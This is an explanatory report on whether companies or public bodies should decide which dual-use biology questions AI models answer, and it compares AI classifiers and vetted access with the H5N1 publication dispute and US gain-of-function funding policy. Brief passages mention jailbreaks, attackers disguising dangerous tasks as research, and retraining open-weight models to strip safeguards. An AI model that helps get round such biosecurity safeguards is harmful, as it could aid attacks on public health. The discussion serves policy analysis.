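# Who should decide which biology questions an AI system answers: companies or public bodies

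## What dual-use biology is and where a limit can be set

Dual-use research is research whose results can be used for both good and harm. In biology, both uses often require the same knowledge. Someone making a live vaccine has to grow the pathogen, the microbe that causes the disease, and so does someone who wants to spread the disease. Both might ask a colleague or an AI model the same question, and the wording would not show which of them was asking. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), from Anthropic, the company that builds the Claude models, gives live vaccines as an example, along with the blood-pressure drug captopril, whose development began with toxic components of snake venom.

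Limits on this kind of knowledge are decades old. Governments attach rules to research grants, universities review experiments, journal editors look over manuscripts, and companies that make DNA to order check their customers' requests. More recently, developers, the companies that build and offer AI models, have begun deciding which biology questions their models answer, and for whom. People disagree about whether companies, public bodies (legislatures, regulators, ministries, state institutes) or some mixture of the two should make that decision.

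The World Health Organization's *Global guidance framework for the responsible use of the life sciences* (2022) adds to the definition that dual-use research has a peaceful aim, and the danger is that someone else will deliberately misuse the results. Laboratory leaks are a separate problem, which biologists call biosafety. Much ordinary microbiology would still qualify as dual-use, so officials use a narrower term, "dual-use research of concern". The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) reserved this term for work whose results someone could use, with little or no modification, to seriously harm public health, agriculture or national security. Experts also had to judge that the work had more than a trivial chance of producing such results.

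Gain-of-function research means experiments that give an organism a new or stronger property. Growing a pathogen in its natural form is dual-use work but not gain-of-function research. Altering the pathogen to grow better in a vaccine maker's cell cultures is gain-of-function research, though it need not put anyone in more danger. As the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) pointed out, the term covers much research that is not high-risk. The dispute concerns a small part of the field, in which scientists expect an experiment to make a potential pandemic pathogen spread more easily or cause worse disease.

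The US government calls the disputed part of dual-use biology "dangerous gain-of-function research". Under the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a project must meet two tests to fall into this category. It must seek, achieve or run a substantial risk of one of seven outcomes, including easier spread, resistance to treatment and the re-creation of an extinct pathogen. It must also be capable of "significant negative societal consequences". The second test requires judgement, and reviewers are supposed to weigh any medical benefit against the harm. Two competent reviewers could disagree on whether a proposal meets that test, which is one reason why it matters who reviews it.

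### From an idea to an organism

An idea for a dangerous organism infects nobody until someone builds it, and along the way other people get several chances to refuse.

The first point where a limit can be set is funding. Most laboratory biology runs on grants, so the funder, usually a government agency or a foundation, can stop a project by declining to pay. Under the 2026 policy, US federal agencies may not fund dangerous gain-of-function research. They may fund "potential" cases, where one of the seven outcomes could happen, only after a single independent review body has examined the plans and made a recommendation. The review should take about 90 days, and the agency makes the final decision.

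The laboratory's own institution reviews the project next. The lead scientist first assesses in writing whether the project might fall under the definition. If it might, a committee at the university or company weighs the risks with the scientist. The US Government requires the committee to have at least five members who know the life sciences and have no stake in the research. Separate federal regulations govern who may possess, use or transfer certain listed pathogens and toxins.

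Journal editors decide whether to publish results. Many voluntarily check manuscripts for possible misuse, but WHO called the practice inconsistent in its *Questions and answers on governing dual-use research* (2026), and there is no international standard for weighing the risks against the benefits.

The data behind a paper can do good or harm separately from the paper. Scientists and database operators normally decide what data to release, and by default they release everything. AI developers then train models on it. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes keeping that default for the vast majority of biological data and restricting access only to a narrow band of new pathogen data, with stricter tiers for riskier data. More than 100 researchers have endorsed a framework of this kind, according to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind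 spot* (2026), which compares it to the handling of sensitive health records.

When anyone asks an AI model for help with a design or an experiment, the developer decides what the model will answer. US funding rules mostly do not govern that decision. The 2026 policy exempts purely computational research, even when it produces designs for new biological agents, unless a country, institution or person on a government list of concern takes part. The policy applies once a researcher proposes to make the designed agent. The White House science office is to convene a group whose only task under the policy is to monitor the overlap of biology and AI.

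Finally, someone has to turn the digital sequence into a molecule. Most laboratories order the DNA, and the company that makes it decides whether to fill the order. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) calls this step a critical control point because every design must go through it to become physical. The paper also notes that benchtop machines increasingly let laboratories make DNA themselves, and a laboratory that does so doesn't need a supplier's consent.

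Not everyone has to pass through all of these points. A company that pays for its own research does not need a federal funder's approval, and a person who plans an attack is unlikely to apply to a university committee or send the results to a journal. The AI model and the DNA order are the two points that someone outside every institution is still likely to meet, and private companies usually make the decision at both. Chan and colleagues warn that safeguards on a model do less to stop insiders, because people who already have authorised access can get around identity checks and monitoring.

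### How an AI model comes to decline a question

A safeguard is any measure a developer uses to stop a model from giving harmful help. Developers can build safeguards into the model during training, add them around the finished model, or apply them to users' accounts.

A developer can set limits during training by leaving hazardous material out of the data, so that the model learns less about it, or by training the model to refuse certain requests. Refusal training suits general-purpose models, which people address in ordinary language. Chan and colleagues argue that such techniques transfer poorly to specialised biological models, which work on protein or DNA sequences. Developers of those models have relied on other measures, such as leaving the genomes of viruses that infect humans out of the training data.

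The second layer is a classifier, a smaller AI system that reads requests or answers and flags those in a restricted category. Anthropic describes how its staff revised one. They rewrote a set of rules, which the company calls a constitution, to define which biology topics are restricted and which are harmless. They took comments from experts inside and outside the company, produced training data that followed the rules, retrained the classifier on it and tested whether it still flagged restricted material.

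A classifier can wrongly flag a harmless request, which is a false positive, or miss a harmful one. Because Anthropic believes a miss in biology could be catastrophic, it sets the boundary cautiously and accepts that the classifier will flag some questions that are very probably innocent. It can safely reduce these false positives only by making the classifier better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. The classifier also has to withstand jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to answer what its safeguards should block. Anthropic warns that sophisticated attackers also know how to make a dangerous task look like ordinary research.

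The developer separately chooses how the system handles a flagged request. The system can refuse outright, or it can use a fallback, which passes the request to a less capable model. Anthropic uses a fallback with Claude Fable 5. Flagged biology questions go to Opus 5, which is less capable in biology and so can give an attacker less help. The user still gets an answer, but a weaker one, even if the user is an honest biologist.

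A classifier given only the text of a request cannot distinguish a vaccine maker from an attacker who types the same sentence. A funding committee knows the scientist's name and institution, and has a full research plan and weeks to consider it. Vetted access, which developers call trusted access, provides some of this information. The developer checks a user's identity, institution and purpose, then loosens the restrictions on that account. Anthropic runs one such scheme for life scientists.

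Classifiers, fallbacks and account checks work only if the developer runs the model on computers it controls. Anyone can download, run and modify the parameters of an open-weight model, so the only safeguards it keeps after release are those built in by training. A user with enough skill can alter those by training the model further.

### Four decisions inside one limit

A limit set by a funder or a company involves four decisions, which different people can make.

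Setting a limit involves four jobs: writing the rule; applying it to a particular proposal, manuscript or request; checking whether the rule, as people actually apply it, stops what it should and lets the rest through; and hearing complaints from researchers who believe the answer was wrong. A rule that lists pathogens leaves little judgment to the person who applies it, while a rule about likely consequences leaves a great deal. The US Government moved from the first kind of rule towards the second between its 2024 and 2026 policies, which left more of the decision to reviewers.

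The table sets out who holds each decision in two of the cases above.

| Decision | US Government, funding policy of July 2026 | Anthropic, biology classifier for Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the rule | The executive branch, under an executive order | Anthropic, with comments from outside experts |
| Applying it | The lead scientist, then the institution, then the funding agency; an independent body advises on "potential" cases | The classifier, automatically, at each request |
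| Checking that it works | The independent body may audit up to 25% of scientists' statements that their work falls outside the rule; the White House may compare agencies | Anthropic, by testing the retrained classifier |
| Hearing complaints | No appeal route in the policy | Anthropic, through feedback from users |

In the funding case, the person who wants the grant is the first to apply the rule and has an obvious reason to decide that it doesn't apply, which is why audits check the "no" answers. In the AI case, one company makes all four decisions, and outsiders only comment on the draft. This lets the company change its rules faster. Anthropic rewrote its rules and retrained the classifier within weeks, whereas the White House has committed to reviewing its policy at least once every four years. But when the company also runs the tests and receives the complaints, a biologist who thinks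 the line is in the wrong place can appeal only to the people who drew it. The federal policy also states no route of appeal for a scientist whose proposal fails.

### Voluntary rules, conditions of funding and laws

Limits also differ in how binding they are. WHO groups laws, guidelines and codes of ethics under the term "policies", which is convenient but doesn't show how the consequences of ignoring them differ.

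A voluntary rule carries no legal penalty, and its author can drop it. The checks that journals make are voluntary. Anthropic's block on biology questions is also voluntary for the company, which presents it as its own choice. But a developer's rule can still bind users strictly, and they have no say in it.

A condition of funding applies only to those who take the money. If they break it, they can lose the grant and, under the 2026 policy, access to federal life-science funds for up to five years. The condition can also cover work that the grant doesn't fund. A university that receives any federal money for the life sciences has to look for dangerous gain-of-function work in its privately funded projects too, and report it. A law applies whether or not people have accepted funding, and courts can enforce it, but a legislature has to pass it or authorize a regulator to make it.

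The US policy of July 2026 combines funding conditions, voluntary guidance and binding law. Recipients of federal money must meet its conditions. Institutions without federal money are "strongly encouraged" to do the same, and warned that failure could count against them if they ever apply for it. Existing regulations on listed pathogens and on exports remain legally binding. In a footnote, the US Government concedes that stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research, including work without government funding, would require a new statute.

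The best-known case of scientists regulating themselves began as a voluntary rule and became a condition of funding within two years. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues to pause experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genes from different species, until they understood the hazards. Everyone complied, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. In February 1975 some 150 scientists, with lawyers and 16 journalists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed, though not unanimously, to resume under strict guidelines. The National Institutes of Health, which paid for most of the work, issued guidelines in July 1976 that matched types of experiment to levels of containment, and it could withhold grants from those who ignored them. Congress passed no restrictive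 law. Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, attributed the success to scientists having raised the alarm themselves and settled the matter before a lasting opposition formed. He doubted that the method would work for later disputes, which involve economic self-interest and moral conflict. Money was already involved in 1975, however, as Stanford University had filed for a patent on the basic technique three months before the meeting. The participants also considered only accidental harm and left biological warfare and other deliberate misuse for later. Public bodies eventually addressed misuse through regulations on who may hold listed pathogens and toxins and, from 2012, through US policies for overseeing dual-use research of concern.

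## The dispute over publishing the H5N1 papers

The US government issued its 2012 policy on dual-use research of concern during a dispute over two papers on bird flu. The dispute is the closest precedent for limiting scientific information itself. The experiments were already finished, and officials, editors and scientists were arguing about who should be able to read the methods.

H5N1, a bird flu, had killed about 60% of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely infected humans and did not spread easily between them. Two groups funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) were studying whether that could change. Ron Fouchier led one at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the universities of Wisconsin and Tokyo. Both made altered viruses that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers commonly use as stand-ins for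 people. Fouchier announced his results at a conference in Malta in September 2011. His paper went to *Science* and Kawaoka's went to *Nature* in October, according to NIH's *Meeting of the NSABB to Review Manuscripts on H5N1 Transmissibility Research* (2012).

### From redaction to full publication

The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a committee of independent experts, to review both manuscripts. The board wanted the journals to print the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments, according to NIH's 20 December *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011). The Department of Health and Human Services agreed and sent the authors and editors this "non-binding" recommendation. In *Vogelpestcrisis (Aviaire influenza)* (2012), the bird flu file of the Dutch lower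 house (Tweede Kamer), the Dutch health minister, Edith Schippers, wrote that the board had never before advised cutting passages from a paper. The researchers accepted the cuts under protest.

In January 2012, flu scientists agreed to a 60-day moratorium on any work that might make highly pathogenic H5N1 more dangerous. Like Berg's pause in 1974, it was voluntary and meant to leave time for discussion. It ended up lasting a year, until January 2013, according to Charatsis in *Setting the Publication of «Dual-use Research» Under the Export Authorisation Process*.

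The Dutch and US governments had meanwhile asked WHO to convene a meeting, which took place in Geneva on 16 and 17 February. The participants preferred full publication and thought a redacted paper would have no added value. Their conditions were a plan for explaining the work to the public and a review of the safety and security questions it raised. They also called for a longer moratorium. CIDRAP News' *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication* reported that two Americans did not support full publication: Paul Keim, who chaired the NSABB, and Anthony Fauci, who ran the NIH institute for infectious diseases. Dutch ministers pointed out to the Tweede Kamer that nobody from security or non-proliferation had attended. This limits the weight the consensus deserves, because flu experts could judge how useful the data were to people tracking the virus but had no special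 knowledge of what an attacker might do with them.

Fouchier and Kawaoka presented unpublished data in Geneva and then revised their manuscripts. The NSABB met again in closed session on 29 and 30 March, this time with a classified security briefing. The NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's revised paper in full. The board voted 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's revised paper after some scientific clarifications.

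The majority had concluded that nobody could quickly misuse the revised papers, because the viruses in them did not appear to be both highly pathogenic and able to spread through the air between ferrets. CIDRAP News' *Major players weigh implications of NSABB H5N1 reversal* reported that Fouchier's revision clarified that the airborne viruses had not killed the ferrets. The six dissenters read the same manuscript but thought his altered viruses seemed as pathogenic as the original strain, and they called the data "immediately and directly enabling". Charatsis infers that the revisions changed little beyond some terminology and the emphasis on benefits. If so, the board reversed itself mainly because most members now understood the experiments differently.

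The NIH director, Francis Collins, and the health secretary, Kathleen Sebelius, accepted the advice on 20 April (Akst, *Publish H5N1 Papers, Says US Gov't*). *Nature* put Kawaoka's paper online a few weeks later, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. Both papers are now free to read.

### Why partial withholding failed

The redaction plan needed a secure way to give the full details to people with a legitimate need for them, such as scientists tracking the virus. The US government had promised one in December, but it still did not exist at the end of March. The NSABB's majority and minority both called the need for one critical, and the board noted that many of the difficulties were legal.

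Without the channel, redaction would have kept the details from health officials as well as from attackers. Some of the virus material had come from Vietnam and Indonesia, and the board worried that other countries would think the United States was withholding information they needed to prepare for outbreaks. In a statement of 30 December, WHO warned that the research could undermine an international framework, agreed that year, on preparing for pandemic flu (reproduced by the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy, 2012).

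A working channel would have required someone to decide which laboratories and ministries in many countries qualified, and to stop them from passing the details on. The Dutch government improvised a version of this for the Geneva meeting by licensing the release of the information to a small circle of health experts under strict conditions. That was manageable for one meeting, but would have been much harder for every laboratory that monitors flu. Vetted access to an AI model follows the same idea, but a developer can revoke it by closing a user's account, whereas nobody can recall a manuscript that a reader has copied.

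The board advised the US health department, which could only ask the authors and journals to comply. US law did not then stop a scientist from posting a paper online, according to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015). After the March vote, Philip Campbell, the editor of *Nature*, told Scientific American that he intended to publish "as soon as possible", subject to any outstanding legal issues (*Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*).

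The December request for redaction also came late. Fouchier had spoken about his results in Malta three months earlier, and editors already had both manuscripts. It is harder to say how much of the disputed detail had become public. Koos van der Bruggen, a Dutch researcher on biosecurity policy, told Arms Control Law that Fouchier later stopped discussing it in public. The risk of a leak was a reason to doubt that redaction would work for long, but the bigger problem was the lack of a channel for sharing the redacted details with researchers who needed them, since even a successful redaction would have kept the details from those researchers.

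### The Dutch export licence

The Dutch government did have a law it could use, a 2009 European Union regulation that required an export licence to send certain listed pathogens, or detailed information on how to develop or produce them, out of the EU. H5N1 was on the list and *Science* is an American journal, so ministers told the Tweede Kamer that Fouchier needed a licence before he could submit his revised manuscript. They said the same of a third paper, which he had written with Kawaoka and the British researcher Derek Smith. In 2026 the US government used export controls to restrict an AI model.

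Fouchier at first refused to apply for an export licence. "We do not want to create a precedent here," he said in CIDRAP News' *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study*. According to Arms Control Law, he risked up to six years in prison and a fine of about $102,000. On 19 April, Van Gerven (2012), a member of parliament, moved in *Vogelpestcrisis (Aviaire influenza)* that the government lift its "publication ban". Henk Bleker, the state secretary responsible for licences, answered in the Tweede Kamer that there was no ban, only a document that needed a licence. In practice the difference was small, because the government could have prevented publication by refusing the licence. Ministers acknowledged to the Tweede Kamer in 2015 that export control was the government's only legal means of doing so.

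On 23 April the government brought thirty experts to the foreign ministry, including specialists in security and non-proliferation, the three researchers and both journals. Bleker later told the Tweede Kamer that the meeting was not meant to produce recommendations. Fouchier applied for a licence the next day, under protest, and received it three days later. Bleker (2012) announced the decision in *Vogelpestcrisis (Aviaire influenza)*, citing the NSABB's advice and the US government's acceptance of it. The NSABB's advice thus influenced a binding decision in the Netherlands, although the committee had no authority over American journals.

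Erasmus Medical Center still went to court to overturn the licence requirement. The regulation exempts information already in the public domain and basic scientific research, which it defines as work "not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim or objective". Fouchier claimed both exemptions, saying he had been studying the basic genetics of airborne spread with methods others had published years before. The foreign ministry replied that the individual experiments had practical goals and that known methods had produced new results.

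The district court in Haarlem ruled for the government on 20 September 2013. According to Charatsis, who worked from the text of the judgment, the judges read the exemptions narrowly because the regulation exists above all to prevent the spread of weapons of mass destruction. They held that showing how a flu strain can become transmissible between mammals is a practical goal, and that Fouchier's team had made choices that led to entirely new outcomes, even if the techniques were old. The court accepted that licensing could delay science and restrict access to findings, but gave more weight to effective monitoring. Fouchier had also objected that no other EU country would demand a licence in a similar case, which the judges dismissed as hypothetical.

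On 15 July 2015 the Amsterdam appeal court annulled that judgment, ruling that the Haarlem court should never have heard the case. Erasmus had received its licence without restrictions, so winning could not have improved its position, and a party could not go to court merely to settle the rule for future cases. The appeal court did not decide whether the paper was basic research or whether the government had been entitled to require a licence. The government told the Tweede Kamer that the export-control system remained intact. Van der Bruggen said most people involved still thought a licence necessary, and that a scientist who wanted to contest the requirement would have to sue before applying.

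The licence rule fit scientific papers awkwardly. Charatsis cites the European Society for Virology's estimate that Dutch scientists alone write about 100 manuscripts a year on listed pathogens, all of which might need checking. He also notes that the law doesn't make clear whether the author or the journal counts as the exporter. Van der Bruggen thought that a paper in a Dutch journal might formally need no licence, although people abroad could read it within minutes. Fouchier also objected to the list, pointing out in CIDRAP News' *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* that it left out H7N9, another bird flu.

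Dutch ministers conceded in 2015 that export licensing applies only at the end of a project and so cannot be used to assess risk early on. The Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences had proposed a standing committee that scientists could consult from the start. The government rejected this, preferring to rely on the research institutions, a biosecurity office at the national health institute and the foreign ministry. Van der Bruggen, who had worked on biosecurity at the academy, objected that neither the biosecurity office nor the ministry was independent enough.

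### The arguments over publication

Supporters of publication said laboratories could watch for the same genetic changes in wild viruses, and governments could use the findings when choosing vaccine strains and stockpiles. They also argued that countries share viruses and data only if they can expect information in return. The NSABB's majority found these benefits plausible but admitted that scientists had not yet confirmed them.

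Opponents doubted that the virus would evolve in nature as it had in the laboratory. The board's minority warned that watching for the wrong changes might distract from more important ones, and that surveillance was too slow to catch a highly transmissible flu before it spread. Schippers reported that other critics questioned whether anyone could make a working vaccine and said the experiments should never have taken place. Critics continued to make that last objection after the papers were published, and in 2014 the US government paused funding for some research of this kind.

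The disagreement over benefits probably mattered less to the vote than the disagreement over danger. Under its test, the NSABB favoured open publication unless someone could directly misuse the information to create a significant near-term risk, or unless the possible harm was too great for any benefit to justify. A member who saw a serious near-term risk therefore had grounds to vote no even if the surveillance benefits were real. The vote depended heavily on whether Fouchier's viruses were both airborne and highly pathogenic, and 18 experts who had the manuscript could not agree on this.

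### Who held which decision

No American body had written a binding rule on what journals could publish. The NSABB assessed the manuscripts using frameworks it had drawn up for weighing risks and benefits, but the authors and editors made the final choice. The Netherlands was bound by an EU rule that drew on lists agreed by the Australia Group, a set of countries that coordinate their export controls. Bleker applied that rule and could have refused the licence.

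Nobody was clearly responsible for checking whether the rules caught the right research. NIH had reviewed Fouchier's proposal before paying for it, and Dutch officials had licensed the laboratory work, but Schippers told parliament that the Dutch safety review had not considered whether the research or its publication was desirable. The Dutch government asked the academy to examine this gap only after the dispute had become international news.

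American and Dutch researchers had very different places to take a complaint. In the United States, the authors went back to the NSABB, the board that had ruled against them, and it changed its advice in just over three months. Erasmus could go to independent courts, but the final judgment came only in 2015 and did not settle whether the government could demand the licence. WHO had no authority over any of the four decisions, though the NSABB agreed to reconsider only after the Geneva meeting.

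## US government rules on gain-of-function research

After the H5N1 dispute, the US government shifted its attention from finished papers to planned experiments. It could not order a journal to withhold a method, but it could refuse to fund the research. In Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024), the virologist Michael Imperiale estimated that perhaps a dozen laboratories worldwide do gain-of-function research of concern. Only a handful are in the United States, where NIH has historically funded the work.

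The dual-use policy of 2012 relied on a list of 15 pathogens. In September 2014 the government also required scientists at federally funded institutions to tell their employers if a project raised concerns. The institution then had to evaluate the project and tell the government whether it agreed, or risk losing federal money. Officials had recently checked a few hundred projects on the 15 pathogens and found a handful that needed special attention, according to Medical Xpress (2014).

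### The funding pause of 2014

On 17 October 2014 the government went further and paused funding for some experiments. The pause covered work that would make influenza, or the coronaviruses behind SARS and MERS, more harmful or better at spreading between mammals through respiratory droplets. The Department of Health and Human Services said the government would use the time to assess the risks and benefits and write a new policy. In its announcement, the U.S. Government (2014) acknowledged that such studies inform pandemic preparations and help scientists develop treatments.

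The White House also asked scientists already doing these experiments to stop. The announcement surprised many of them and left them unsure how to proceed, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Suspends Risky Disease Research*. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist then at Harvard who had long argued for tighter control, called it "really excellent news".

According to the Congressional Research Service's *A Federal Pause in Potentially Risky Influenza Research*, the pause would last until the executive branch adopted a new policy. The executive branch took more than three years to do so.

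### How a project went through P3CO

OSTP's *Recommended Policy Guidance for Departmental Development of Review Mechanisms* (2017), published that January in the last days of the Obama administration, asked agencies to set up reviews along lines that the NSABB had proposed in 2016. An agency with a suitable review process could then resume support for the paused research (Congressional Research Service, 2022). In December 2017, HHS adopted its version, called Potential Pandemic Pathogen Care and Oversight (P3CO), and lifted its funding pause at the same time.

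P3CO applied to research reasonably expected to create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen, meaning one made more transmissible or virulent in humans. The *Enhanced Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight Framework*, from the HHS preparedness and response office (ASPR), excludes pathogens found in nature, however great their pandemic potential. A laboratory could study a dangerous wild virus without this review, but needed it to make a milder virus spread like a pandemic one.

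A proposal first went through ordinary peer review for scientific merit. If the funding agency, usually part of NIH, then thought the work met the definition, it referred the project to HHS with an analysis of the risks and benefits and a plan for reducing the risks. A multidisciplinary review group assessed these documents and could ask for changes. HHS said the group's conclusions were to "help inform funding agency decisions", so the agency that had chosen the project still made the final decision.

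Two projects passed peer review in 2013 and received money under special conditions. After the 2014 pause began, the funder redirected the money to other work under the same grants. In 2018 it referred both projects to the HHS review group, which found them acceptable for funding but recommended changes to increase the benefits and lower the risks. HHS later summarized this history in ASPR's *Research Reviewed Under the HHS P3CO Framework*.

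By early 2023 the group had reviewed only three projects. A low number is not surprising if Imperiale's estimate is right. But the count cannot show whether funders referred every project they should have, because the department saw only what they sent. An official who thought a project was harmless, or who wanted it to go ahead, could keep it out of the review by deciding it did not meet the definition.

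The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticised this part of the system in January 2023. It found that HHS had set no standard for "reasonably anticipated", so two officials could judge the same proposal differently. It also recommended that HHS tell researchers, Congress and the public more about who took part in the reviews and their expertise.

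The government asked the NSABB in February 2022 to evaluate P3CO and the older dual-use policy, and the board reported in 2023. According to PharmaNewsIntelligence, the board wanted federal review to cover more research. An earlier draft had proposed extending review beyond pathogens with a high fatality rate. As Zimmer and Mueller (2022) wrote in the New York Times, Covid kills a small share of the people it infects but spreads so easily that it devastated the world. The board also discussed software that could identify ways to make a pathogen spread faster.

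### The 2024 policy and Executive Order 14292

In May 2024 the White House put dual-use research and enhanced pathogens under one policy. It replaced the earlier short list with broad categories that might cover more pathogens, and addressed threats to crops and livestock as well as people, according to ASCP's *White House Announces Tighter Regulations For Research On Dangerous Microbes And Toxins* (2024). More studies would need special review, though Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) noted that the rules were narrower than a proposal from the year before.

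Lipsitch and two colleagues from Johns Hopkins, Tom Inglesby and Anita Cicero, thought the policy would greatly improve oversight but saw gaps in its treatment of private funding and AI tools. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *New policy would boost oversight of risky research* (2024) summarises their essay.

The policy operated only briefly, if at all. Agencies and universities had a year to prepare, so it was due to start in May 2025. Reason (2025) reported that the new Trump administration had suspended it that January. On 5 May, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which required a replacement.

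The order broadened the definition of dangerous gain-of-function research and ended federal funding for it in "countries of concern" such as China. It also directed agencies to suspend experiments already under way until a permanent policy was ready, and required new rules for screening DNA orders. Two days later, NIH announced that it would not consider new grants for work meeting the definition. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reported that several experts told *Science* the wording was so vague that it could stop low-risk studies with large benefits. Lipsitch cautiously supported the order.

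The White House science office had 120 days, until the start of September 2025, to replace the 2024 policy. Reason reported later that month that the office had missed the deadline. The office approved the new policy on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. The order also required a strategy within 180 days for research done without federal money, but the 2026 policy still describes this as something for a working group to explore.

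NIH paused 40 projects in 2025, and about half of them involved tuberculosis, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a news report in *Science*. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and antibiotics can treat it, so scientists don't usually expect it to cause the kind of dangerous outbreak that started the debate. Other paused projects studied human antibodies against deadly viruses without using the pathogens directly.

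### What the 2026 policy prohibits

The US government's Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research, released on 28 July 2026, bars federal money for dangerous gain-of-function research. Earlier policies had required extra review. In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), NIH director Jay Bhattacharya called the ban the first explicit prohibition of its kind.

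The ban depends on seven outcomes and on the harm they could do to society. In general terms, the outcomes are:

- making a biological agent more harmful;
- weakening the immune response or a vaccine against it;
- making it resist treatment or escape detection;
- making it more stable or easier to spread;
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects;
- making a population of people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
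- creating or re-creating an extinct or eradicated agent.

A footnote lists "mirror organisms" under the first outcome. These would be microbes built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in natural life, and in theory they could endanger all living things. Scientists disagree about whether a ban is premature, according to 虎嗅网. The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson, who supports the policy, notes that most of the seven outcomes already appeared in the Fink report, a 2004 US study of dual-use biology (*New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*). The larger change is to the range of agents the US Government covers, which now includes any microorganism, infectious material or biological toxin that can harm a living thing, as well as microbes that spoil food or damage materials.

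The definition of harm to society is just as wide. It includes both trade losses for an important farm product and a surge in hospital admissions that disrupts the health system, so a crop experiment that could lose farmers an export market and a flu experiment that could start a pandemic can both meet the test. The harm may come from information as well as from an organism.

The government's other category is "international research of concern". Agencies may not fund any life-science research in a country of concern, or research abroad by an institution or person of concern, regardless of the organism studied. If research in another foreign country could threaten health or security and that country's oversight is inadequate, the agency must assess the threat and the institution's ability to control it before funding the work. Officials had 120 days to draw up the lists of countries, institutions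 and people.

### Who classifies a project, and what a mistake can cost

The lead scientist writes an assessment, an official at the institution then certifies that the application is accurate, and the funding agency looks for cases they both missed. According to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research*, institutions have to evaluate all their life-science projects, including those that nobody considers risky.

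Scientists must continue to classify their research after receiving a grant. If an experiment turns out to meet the definition of dangerous research, the scientist must stop immediately and tell the institution and the funder within 24 hours. If a scientist fails to recognise and report such an unexpected result, both the scientist and the institution risk losing grants and receiving the five-year exclusion.

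Recipients must also accept that their compliance is "material" to the government's decision to pay. The term comes from the False Claims Act, which lets the government sue people who knowingly obtain federal money through false statements. A false answer on a form could therefore lead to a lawsuit as well as the loss of a grant, though an honest scientific mistake would be a poor basis for a lawsuit.

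These duties mostly do not apply to purely computational work. The policy gives the planned interagency group on AI and biology no deadline and no power to approve or stop a project, although Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) described the group as a new oversight body. The NSABB was discussing risky software in 2022, and Lipsitch and his colleagues raised AI tools in 2024, so the government has known of the gap for at least four years but has not written a rule for it.

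### From a list to a judgement of consequences

With a list, a scientist can look up the pathogen and know within a minute whether the rule applies. But whoever writes the list has to think of every dangerous organism in advance. A list of known pathogens cannot include one that nobody has made yet, and it treats any organism it omits as safe. Wain-Hobson favours case-by-case review because no number of lists could cover everything biology might produce.

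A rule based on consequences can cover a new organism as soon as someone proposes making it. But the scientist must now predict what the experiment will produce and how that could affect hospitals, farms or trade. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, objected in the report translated by 虎嗅网 that researchers do experiments because they often cannot predict the results.

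The government exaggerates how sudden the change was. HHS contrasted the new approach with "a limited list of pathogens", but the 2024 policy had already moved to broad categories, and officials had always had to judge what an experiment would do under P3CO. The 2026 policy does extend that judgement from a small class of pandemic pathogens to almost everything that can cause disease, and it includes a ban and heavy penalties.

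Predictability now depends on how clearly the policy separates banned research from research that needs review. Research with "a substantial risk" of one of the seven outcomes cannot receive funding, while research that "could potentially" lead to one can, after review. The policy doesn't define a substantial risk. An outcome counts as a potential one only if experts would expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood", which excludes remote possibilities. But the rules on risk mitigation plans make the distinction confusing again, because every "potential" project needs such a plan, yet the definitions say that it must not be a plan for allowing "potential" research to go ahead.

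The day after the policy came out, the American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) called the boundary between the two categories "ambiguous as written" and warned that broad definitions and high penalties would hold back work on infectious disease. The text supports the complaint about ambiguity. Whether the policy will stop as much research as the society fears depends on guidance that agencies still had to write.

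### The government's case and its critics

Health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. argued in the HHS announcement that the government should not fund research that could put Americans at risk, and that earlier oversight had been weak. The department said vaccines, treatments and diagnostic tests could continue under safeguards. According to an official US government summary, the policy turns several "complex and subjective policies into a single, clear standard". Bhattacharya said in the Wall Street Journal that funders would no longer assess their own work.

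He had a point about P3CO, under which the funder chose what to refer for review. The new independent review body carries out audits and also receives scientists' statements, including negative ones, on potentially dangerous projects that funders are considering. But the funding agencies set up the body, its members may be government officials, and the funding agency still makes the final decision. The body is more independent than the old arrangement but less independent than a regulator with its own powers. According to Reason, public oversight outside the department that funds the research would require an act of Congress.

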